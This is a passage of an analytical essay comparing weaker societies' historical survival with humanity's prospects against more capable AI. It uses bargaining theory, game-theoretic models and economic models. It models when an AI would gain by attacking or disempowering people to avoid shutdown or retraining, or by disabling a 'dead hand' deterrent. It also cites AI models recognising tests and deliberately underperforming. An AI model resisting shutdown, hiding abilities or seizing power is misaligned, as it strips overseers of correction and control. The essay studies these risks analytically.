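War is only one way to lose independence, but it is the best documented. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) studied 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. It measured each side's strength by multiplying its armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. Even after this adjustment, the stronger side in every war was at least five times as strong as the weaker side.

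The weaker side won almost 30% of these wars, and it did better over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the weaker side's share as 11.8% for 1800–1849 and 51.2% for 1950–1999. The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which slightly inflates the weaker side's share. But a stalemate may be enough for a people that only wants its rulers to leave.

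Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends on the combination of strategies the two sides use. The stronger side can attack the enemy's army directly or use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. The weaker side can defend itself with a regular army or with guerrillas who avoid pitched battles. When two regular armies fight, or the stronger side uses barbarism against guerrillas, the stronger side keeps its advantage, and it won 76% of such wars. When the approaches differed, as when a regular army chased guerrillas, the weaker side won 63% of the wars.

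He attributes this to how long the wars last. Wars with mismatched strategies lasted 4.86 years on average, while the others lasted 2.69. People in a strong country expect a quick victory, so a long war makes their leaders look incompetent, and the country may eventually give up. By his measure, the United States alone was about 49 times as strong as North Vietnam. He thinks it had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but it still withdrew in 1973 without getting what it wanted.

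The 63% comes from only 22 mismatched wars, out of the 170 whose strategies he could classify. The theory doesn't explain most of the weaker side's successes, including Adwa and Japan's victories over China and Russia, because they came in wars where the strategies matched.

Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide, a population willing to help them and an enemy that shows some restraint. In 1900, after the British had captured their capital, the Boers of South Africa were closely divided over whether to fight on as guerrillas. Their faith in British civility persuaded them to do so. The British then put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war.

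### Would the same protections work against machines?

These cases suggest six things that helped weaker societies: distance, the cost of occupation, rivals to play off against each other, the ability to learn the stronger side's methods, usefulness to that side, and norms against conquest. All six worked against human conquerors, but a capable AI system could copy itself, think much faster and have no homeland.

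Distance would help least. Italy had to ship soldiers and shells to Ethiopia, while an AI system can copy itself to another continent over a cable. It may even start out inside the society it threatens. Distance would still matter for physical control, because an AI system would need robots or obedient people on a street to hold it. AI systems would also be harder to threaten in return, because they would have no homeland to invade or capital city to capture.

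Occupation was hard for human conquerors to sustain because soldiers died, taxpayers complained and voters lost patience. A machine that loses a robot loses some equipment, and the program that controlled the robot can run somewhere else. The machine doesn't have to answer to bereaved parents and may be able to wait for decades. Sabotage could still hurt it if it depended on power stations and factories that people could reach. But sabotage would be a poor basis for confidence, because such resistance has usually depended on the enemy's restraint.

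Playing rivals off against each other looks more promising. Menelik bought guns from one European power to use against another, and a human government might get help from one AI system against another. But copies of the same system may have the same aims, so they might not be rivals. Even real rivals may prefer to divide a weaker state among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland.

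Japan's method is probably the hardest to repeat. Rifles worked as well for Japanese soldiers as for European ones, and Japanese officers were as intelligent as the Europeans who taught them. If a machine's advantage lies in its mind, people can't gain that advantage by buying equipment, although some hope that human enhancement would narrow the gap. People could use AI systems of their own, but then they would depend on the kind of agent they were trying to resist. Japan also had about fifty years between the arrival of the American ships and its victory over Russia. Machines that think and improve much faster than people may not leave that much time.

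Being useful to a stronger power did more to win weaker peoples better terms of subjection than to keep them independent. Tlaxcala was indispensable to Cortés in 1521, which won it privileges within the Spanish empire, but not independence. Its position was strongest before the Aztecs fell, when it could still have changed sides. People are now far more useful to AI systems than Tlaxcala was to Spain, because the systems can't run without human labour. But as Butler foresaw, this will last only until machines can do the work themselves.

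The norm against conquest has the best recent record, since states have very rarely been eliminated by force since 1945. Fazal credits the United States with imposing the norm, and she warned in her book that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), she writes that the norm is now crumbling and that other powers may be tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia is allowed to keep parts of Ukraine. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) argues that President Trump's threats to take territory by force challenge a principle that goes back to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war.

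A norm could restrain machines in two ways. Developers might train machines to accept it, a chance that victims of human conquest never had with their conquerors. Or other agents might punish a machine that broke it, if they were strong enough. Training alone would give people something like Pettit's kind master, while punishment would be an outside check.

So rivals, usefulness and norms seem more likely to protect independence than distance, resistance or imitation, and the first three all depend on arrangements that people would have to make before the machines became much stronger. That ranking is tentative, because everyone in these histories was human. Conquerors needed food and sleep, grew old, and could be killed by an arrow. They usually wanted subjects who would work, pay taxes or convert, which gave them a reason to keep most of the conquered alive. Menelik could recognise Italy's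 aims because he was building an empire himself. Even so, people with similar minds badly misjudged one another, as Atahualpa did when he agreed to meet Pizarro. An AI system might have goals that no conqueror ever had, and people might find them much harder to recognise.

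## Would humans and more capable machines fight or settle?

Siam kept its independence by giving up territory, while Ethiopia had to fight. If people and a powerful AI system wanted incompatible things, they too could settle or fight. Settling seems better for both, because war destroys things that both sides want. Political scientists have long asked why states go to war anyway. Their answers may apply to machines better than the histories do, because they mostly assume only that each side has aims and pursues them sensibly, not that soldiers need food or voters lose patience.

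### What both sides would accept

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two states would ever fight when they could agree on terms that reflected the likely result of a war and avoid the losses from fighting. He argued that explaining a war requires showing why the two sides couldn't find a deal they both preferred, not only that each had something to gain from fighting.

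Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory or the world's computing power. The stronger side would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. Both would prefer a peaceful split to war if it gave the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists however lopsided the odds are, because both sides lose something by fighting.

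The weaker side may consider every settlement in the range unfair. If the stronger side's chance of winning rose to 0.95, it would accept no less than 0.85 of what is in dispute, and the weaker side would be better off getting nothing than fighting. People could live in peace with machines on such terms but lose their independence.

Some things are harder to divide than territory, such as the power to switch a machine off, which people either have or don't. Fearon argues that the two sides can usually take turns, pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. A lottery with the same odds as a war would spare both sides the damage of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bargains better than war exist even when the sides can't divide what they want and like to gamble. But the side that lost the lottery could still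 go to war.

### Bluffing

Bargaining can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, each will settle for anything over $30. But if both are certain they would win, each will demand at least $80, and no deal is possible.

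Something like this happened before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it couldn't just tell the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

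People could underestimate a machine that hid its abilities, as Russia underestimated the Japanese army. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites research showing that AI models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them. But developers can look for hidden abilities in ways Russia couldn't, by running a system thousands of times and retraining it to try harder.

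Better information doesn't always bring peace, though. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and fought him once it was fairly sure. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Similarly, better tests might convince people that a machine's aims were worse than they had feared.

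### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

Even if neither side is hiding anything, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe that it will still honour the deal later, when it could demand more. This commitment problem can cause a war that both sides would like to avoid.

Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing something that produces a benefit of 1 in every period. Both sides value a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit today, so receiving all of it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, each side loses 1, and the winner takes the entire benefit from then on. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.7, but because the AI is improving, that probability will be only 0.05 from the next period on.

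War today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to humans and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the AI. Together they would get 8 of the available 10, so both could gain from a peaceful deal. If they could permanently commit to a deal, any that gave humans between 60% and 80% of the benefit in every period would be better for both than fighting.

But from the next period, the AI could get 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 by going to war, so it wouldn't settle for less. That leaves at most 1.5 for humans, which is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to them today. Even if the AI lets them have all of today's benefit, peace is worth at most 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 to them. They would do better to fight now and get 6.

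The figure of 2.35 is generous. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes a demand that the other side must accept or fight. After the shift, humans would expect to lose more from a war than they gained, so the AI could demand everything, and peace would be worth only 1.

Neither side in this example is confused, and the AI may not want to attack anyone. Fearon stresses that a declining state may start a war because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it expects an invasion. For humanity, that peace could be domination. The "war" might start undramatically, with people shutting down data centres while they still can.

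Real cases are rarely this clear. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would become too strong, and Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war. But he doesn't think the fear caused the war by itself, because the leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

Powell finds that commitment problems lead to war when a large shift in power happens too fast. A slower decline could keep the peace in the example. If humans' chance of winning fell in suitable steps from 0.7 to 0.33 over eight periods before dropping to 0.05, the AI could make peace more attractive than war throughout by giving humans the whole benefit in each of those periods. Merely postponing a sudden drop would not help, because humans would face the same choice just before it.

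A first-strike advantage makes a deal harder to keep. Suppose the stronger side would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first but only 0.55 if the other side did, and that war again costs each side 0.1 of a prize worth 1. The stronger side now needs at least 0.75 to leave the other alone, but the other will attack if it has to give up more than 0.65, so no split of the prize satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars and thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems worse. A cyberattack or a sudden mass shutdown might give the attacker such an advantage, but nobody knows how large it would be.

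### A game between humans and AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that current law would push humans and AI systems into a fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) presents what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and artificial general intelligence. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it at will, with the state's backing. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system will want to prevent this if it can't achieve its own goals after being replaced.

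Each side can attack or ignore the other. By "attack" Salib and Goldstein mean an attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals, permanently if possible, since a beaten opponent might otherwise recover and strike back. For humans, this includes shutdown and retraining. For the AI, it could mean killing people or only disempowering them. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
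|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to switch it off.

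Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a successful attacker gains more than it would from peace. They acknowledge that other games are possible, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their table shows how a fight could arise rather than how likely one is.

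Salib and Goldstein also limit the argument to "moderate-power" systems, meaning AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way. People can reliably control weaker systems, while much stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. In between, both sides have reason to fear a war. Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to be the most common kind in the short and medium term. Mossakowski and Grass report that the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig is more worried about this stage, because even a brief period in which each side could hurt the other might push them into war.

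The model has one human player and one AI player. Salib and Goldstein justify the single AI player by arguing that millions of copies with identical goals might act together, and that the first such system might discourage investment in others. But companies may build several systems with different aims. A system that attacked humanity might then have to share its gains with rival systems or fight them next, which would make attacking less attractive.

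Humans are even less like a single player. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gains from replacing a faulty AI system, while everyone else bears much of the risk that the system will retaliate. So a company might start a fight that humanity as a whole would rather avoid. States might also threaten one another over AI projects.

### When would an attack pay?

How much a machine would lose by being shut down depends on its goals. A system whose only goal was to cure cancer might prefer to be replaced by a successor that was better at it, and one whose only goal was to finish today's task would lose little if someone deleted it next week. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies most clearly to a system with long-term goals that its successor would not share.

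In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when a more capable machine would gain by attacking humans. The machine earns a reward *r* in every period until people shut it down, which they do with probability *p* per period. It values each period's reward at *γ* times the previous one. If it never attacks, its expected reward is *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). It can instead end human control for good, at a one-time loss of *C*. It then misses one period's reward but keeps all the later ones, for a total of *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*. It attacks if the second amount is larger.

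Whether the machine gains by attacking depends heavily on how much it cares about the distant future. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50.25 periods' reward, and freedom from shutdown is worth 99. The machine gains by attacking if the attack reduces its reward by less than about 48.75 periods' worth. If *γ* is 0.9, the two amounts are about 9.2 and 9, so the machine would not attack even if attacking took away none of its reward.

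Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds, which fits a high-power system better than the ones that interest Salib and Goldstein. If a failed attack instead led to immediate shutdown, and *γ* were 0.99, a machine with a 50% chance of success would expect 49.5 periods' worth of reward from a free attack, slightly less than it would get by cooperating.

Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if the machine faces no penalty for attacking, because people who understood this would shut it down first. In his model, an aligned system is one that faces an enormous penalty for attacking people. But he fixes the chance of shutdown in advance, so the two sides cannot bargain over it. If people could credibly reduce that chance from 1% to 0.1%, the machine would gain by attacking only if the penalty were below about 8 periods' reward, rather than 48.75. This suggests that people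 could make themselves safer by promising not to use the off switch.

### The right not to be shut down

Salib and Goldstein consider a legal version of that promise. Under it, a company may not needlessly delete an AI system or change its goals, but may still make it work for the company all the time. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans get 3,500 from its work, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would therefore exploit the AI, and it would accept this rather than fight.

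They think this peace would be fragile. If people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain more by attacking them than by leaving them alone. The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would obey only in return for more than 1,000, and humans would then get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. No degree of protection would satisfy both sides in that case.

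The promise is also hard to believe. Humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right once they were losing too much. People who expected the AI to grow stronger would have a reason to attack while they still could. And if people managed to bind themselves never to use the off switch, they would give up one of their checks on the machine.

Mossakowski and Grass would accept this loss of control, at least eventually. They want people to raise a developing AI somewhat as parents raise a child, gradually giving up control, and then to negotiate with it. This might avoid a war, but people would give up some of what they would otherwise have fought to keep, and they would have to hope that the upbringing had worked.

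### The right to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations, which aren't human, already have these rights. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. A company might give an AI system some computing time to use as it liked, in return for a vaccine. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

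In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as they don't go to war. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent, so both do better to keep trading. Unlike protection from shutdown, trade makes both sides richer, which gives each a reason to preserve the other's rights.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also find that trade is correlated with peace, though a substantial minority find the opposite. Britain and Germany, for example, traded heavily before 1914 and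 still went to war. All of this evidence comes from relations between humans, so it may not apply to relations between humans and machines.

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed, but this is true only up to a point. At a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 today. The factor would have to be above 0.9994 for the total to exceed 5,000. Very frequent trades might meet this condition, since few agents would care much whether they got something this minute or the next. But if future trade were worth too little today compared with what an attacker could seize now, no number of trades would be enough.

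In that case, repetition wouldn't help. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again, but only if they survive being cheated. Fearon compares such a situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Even with enough trade to make peace the better option, war remains possible, because a side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Rights would make it reasonable to keep the peace with a trusted partner, but they wouldn't create the trust. Fearon thinks two states in this position should usually be able to agree on peace by talking, which is more encouraging than the original game.

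A more serious problem is that the 5,000 is a fixed sum, whereas an AI system that had defeated humanity could keep producing things with the resources it had taken. It would prefer peace only if it expected to gain more from trading with people than from working without them. That depends on whether people would still have something useful to sell, such as work that the AI could do better itself but would rather not spend its computing power on.

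The model also requires that neither side know in advance when the trading will end. If both could foresee when the AI would become strong enough to take everything at little risk, people might attack before then. Salib and Goldstein make much the same argument against a right not to be shut down. They think trade avoids the problem because it benefits both, but that depends on how the two sides share the gains.

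In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, suppose that peaceful trade raises the benefit in each period from 1 to 2, and that war would end the trade. After the shift, peace is worth 20 in total, and the AI could still get 8.5 by fighting. Humans could therefore receive up to 11.5, and peace could be worth as much as 2 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 12.35 to them today, about twice what they would get from war. But if the AI could dictate terms after the shift, it could keep all 20. Peace would then be worth at most 2 to humans, so they would again do better to attack.

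Property rights might also make the shift happen sooner. An AI system that could keep its earnings could buy computing power, run more copies of itself and earn still more. Salib and Goldstein's own example of a payment to an AI system is computing power, which is probably the payment most likely to make it stronger. States face a similar problem when they bargain over land with military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

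Fearon adds that this kind of war requires fairly special conditions, in which even the smallest possible concession would abruptly change the balance of power. An hour of computing time is a much smaller concession than an island, so people selling it could stop if they noticed in time that the balance was shifting. He also points out that a rising state may have reason to limit its own strength to avoid attack. An AI system might therefore agree to cap the computing power it owns. People would need to be able to check what it owned, and the cap would have to be low enough that they could still enforce it.

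## Would being useful to stronger machines protect humanity?

As long as an AI system needed something from people, they could limit how much computing power it owned. Some economists and company heads expect that need to last. Mohseni (2026) collects several versions of this hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that if AI complements workers instead of replacing them, people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Butler hoped for something similar in 1863.

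Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, thinks trade can create new value, so the common retort that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing worth buying is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful work in places people can't reach, such as the inside of a wall, if anyone could explain the job to them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so AI systems may well find something to buy from people, but the price could be very low.

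### Comparative advantage

A machine that did every job better than people might still want to hire them. Salib and Goldstein explain why with the example of a lawyer called Alice and an accountant called Betty. Alice bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice to produce one.

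Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. Salib and Goldstein concede that AI systems could copy themselves and work in parallel. If Alice could rent a copy of herself for $20 an hour, the copy would finish the return for $10, and Betty couldn't charge more than that.

The same ceiling applies to wages. Suppose an AI system can sew 100 garments a day and a person can sew 5. If a day of the AI system's time costs *w*, each of its garments costs *w*/100, so no employer would pay the person more than 5 × *w*/100, or *w*/20, for a day's sewing. The person can earn up to $100 a day if *w* is $2,000, but at most $2 if *w* is $40, which is below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, but may not earn enough from it to live on.

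The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni summarises, thinks many people could still have well-paid jobs, because the total amount of AI is limited, which would keep the price of a day of AI work high. But he makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

People may also stay better than machines at some jobs for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots could remain worse than people at delicate manual tasks, and that systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain work. Salib and Goldstein don't expect these advantages to last forever. People could also sell land or minerals, but only once.

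The theory also assumes that the stronger side has to trade for what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody needs to trade with people whom they can force to work or whose resources they can take.

### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, continued growth requires more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but not more supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Each person's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power it would take to replace them.

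Restrepo explains why people wouldn't keep some essential jobs to themselves, as comparative advantage might seem to imply. If one of these jobs were left to people alone, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. It would therefore be worth putting computers on that job too, even if they were more useful elsewhere at first.

If wages reflect the computing power that workers save, workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero and almost all income would go to the owners of computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people together perform at most about 10²⁸. He also cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

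A tiny share of an enormous economy could still provide a good living. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than they were before automation, because if they weren't, some workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. But this argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to compete for them with the AI economy. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, which would limit the damage to wages.

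In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers would start from an economy already partly automated. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not even receive what their work was worth.

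*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is gloomier. It ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate. If there is no limit to how hard human tasks can be, and enough hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, computers eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, while some tasks still need people, if automation spreads faster than the economy builds up machines and other capital. Labour then stops being scarce, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. In simulations where full automation takes 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as in an ordinary economy, but wages collapse.

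These results are compatible because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without computers. Wages could be higher than in that economy and still be far below today's.

Korinek and Suh find that society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but society would lose a growing share of output. Both policies would work only while people could still enforce them.

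Good wages wouldn't necessarily give people leverage either. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. After full automation, he writes, "we would not be missed". A judge whose job was reserved for humans might earn plenty, but the machines would lose nothing if she went on strike.

### When would exchange be enough?

Mohseni asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, which gives them a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are when people use them. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people had everything, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, so people need only a share of 1/*s* to live as well as before. If *s* is 10, they need a tenth.

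An AI with capability *κ* produces *κ* for each unit of resources it has, but only if people get enough to sustain their work and the institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction *θ* of that amount, where *θ* is AI autonomy from humans, the share of its output that AI could still produce if humans supplied nothing.

Suppose *κ* is 100, *s* is 10 and people need 5% of the resources to keep working. If *θ* is 0.6, the AI can take everything and produce 60, or give people 10% and produce 90. It does better by keeping them, and would give them up to 40% of the resources if it had to. If *θ* is 0.95, it can produce 95 alone, so it would give people at most 5%, half of what they need to live as well as before.

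So exchange can keep people at their old living standard only if *θ* is below 1 minus the larger of two shares, the one that sustains their work and the one that restores their old living standard. Here the limit is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Capability does not affect this limit. If *κ* were 1,000, every output in the example would be ten times as large, but the AI would make the same choices. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, as well as what the systems can do.

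Even below this limit, people may not get a good deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them just enough resources to keep them working, provided they would be even worse off without a deal. In the example, they get 5% of the resources, which leaves them with about 62% of their old payoff, even if the AI depends on them completely. Across 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values, a deal that was good for both sides was possible in 62% of cases, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. Those percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

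Competition between AI systems for human workers would raise wages, but never above 1 − *θ* of the resources, so people would have nothing left to sell once *θ* reached 1.

### How much would an AI have to care?

Once an AI no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, they will keep their old living standard only if it cares about them. In the model, the AI gives human welfare a weight of *α*, which Mohseni calls its alignment, and its own output a weight of 1 − *α*. At *α* = 0 the AI cares only about its own output, and at *α* = 1 it cares only about people.

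With *θ* at 1, leaving people the share they need costs the AI *κ*/*s* in output and gives them a payoff of 0.632. It gains from doing so only if *α* × 0.632 is greater than (1 − *α*) × *κ*/*s*. Alignment must therefore be at least

(*κ*/*s*) / (*κ*/*s* + 0.632).

If *s* is 10, this comes to 0.61 for an AI with a capability of 10, 0.94 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000. At a capability of 100, the AI would have to value a unit of human welfare about 16 times as much as a unit of its own output. Very small defects in its alignment could then leave people worse off than before.

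But the rise towards 1 depends on the strong assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. In the model, the human payoff can never exceed 1, while the AI's output keeps growing with its capability. This assumption might fit a machine that wanted to calculate ever more digits of pi, but it would not fit one that wanted to run one railway well.

When Mohseni instead assumed that the value of the AI's output didn't grow with its capability, none of the 16,384 combinations required alignment of 0.9 or more. Growth in human productivity also helps. If *s* rises in step with *κ*, the required alignment stays at 0.61, because each advance that gives the AI more use for resources also reduces what people need. Mohseni doubts this could continue indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

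The numbers also depend on the units. Counting the AI's output in hundreds would turn a capability of 100 into 1 and lower the required alignment from 0.94 to 0.14, though the machine would be the same. So nobody could test a real system and declare it safe because it scored 0.95. But whatever the units, if an AI's demand for resources keeps growing faster than people's ability to live well on less, almost any indifference to people eventually becomes too much.

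### Threats and chokepoints

Mohseni's second source of leverage is the ability to do damage, which people might have even if they had nothing to sell. At full autonomy, a selfish AI would leave people at their old living standard only if they could destroy a larger share of its potential output than the share of resources they needed. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of that output.

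Deterring an AI by threatening sabotage gets harder as the AI grows. Losing 20 units matters a lot to an AI that could produce 100, but much less to one that could produce 1,000. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AI systems value if they took over, modelled on the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after the leadership had died. Such a system would have to keep up with the AI's growth, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before trying to take over. If the threat were the AI's only reason to keep the peace, the AI would also be better off without the people making the threat.

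Whether people gain from either kind of leverage also depends on whether its holders compete with each other. If a village has two plumbers, they may undercut each other until neither earns more than he would by staying at home. Mohseni proves a similar result for AI. If several identical groups of people can supply what the AI needs, each group gets only what it would have got without a deal, however much the AI depends on the supply. The groups can avoid this by selling jointly, as workers do through a trade union.

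Chips could give a few people such leverage. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This elite stays above its old living standard without any alignment until *θ* reaches about 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI's alignment to be 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. But most of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they matched the elite in both, they would need no alignment when *θ* is 0.5.

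The calculation does show why it may be wrong to treat humanity as a single unit. A government that controlled the only advanced chip factories could keep strong control over AI, but its citizens might gain very little. Mohseni cites research on oil, which found that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them.

### Could people simply be left alone?

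Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who mostly want goods and services would take few resources to satisfy, and an AI with limited aims would gain little by taking what they had. It could also get rich lawfully, without risking a failed takeover.

Mohseni accepts much of Barnett's argument. People keep their old living standard if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from them, even though neither side needs the other. But an AI could also impoverish people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, just as a tenant can lose his home when someone richer offers the landlord more rent. So Barnett's argument is strongest for an AI with modest aims and weakest for one that can always use more resources.

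Being left alone would not give people independence either. An AI that tolerated them only while it suited its purposes would resemble Pettit's kind master, however well they lived. Mohseni extends the model to people who also value being able to correct the AI. In one case, they give control half the weight in their payoff, and the AI has all the bargaining power and fully values its current goal. The AI will then let them keep control only if its alignment is at least 0.17 when they have a 10% chance of correcting it, or at least 0.67 when they are certain to correct it. The better their oversight works, the more the AI must care about them to accept it. The alignment required doesn't rise with the AI's capability, and the requirement applies even to an AI with limited goals.

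The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters most that all parties accept the same law, not that they share the same values. People could then live on the income from what they own, as pensioners do, which would solve the problem of wages. With *s* at 10, people who owned a tenth of the world's resources could live as well as before without working. Restrepo suggests spreading ownership more widely, either with a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource.

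Pensioners are an encouraging example, because few people propose to rob them even though they no longer work. But most younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the courts that protect pensions are run by people too. Mohseni replies to Hanson that if people have lost their leverage, something else must enforce the law. Either another AI enforces it, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or the law is built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

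A defender of Hanson could answer that AI systems would want secure property among themselves, and that robbing humans would make every owner nervous. This might protect humans, but owners can protect one another's property and still exclude outsiders. The Spaniards in Mexico enforced contracts among themselves in court while they broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them conquer it.

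### Mitochondria, chickens and horses

Very unequal biological partners can stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside much larger cells for over a billion years. Most of the mitochondria's original genes have moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and human mitochondria have only 37 left. Mitochondria can no longer live on their own, and their host largely controls them.

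Mitochondria have lasted because their host cells still need them. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, had lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them dispensable. Mitochondria had been useful to its ancestors for a billion years, but that didn't prevent their loss once the organism had an alternative.

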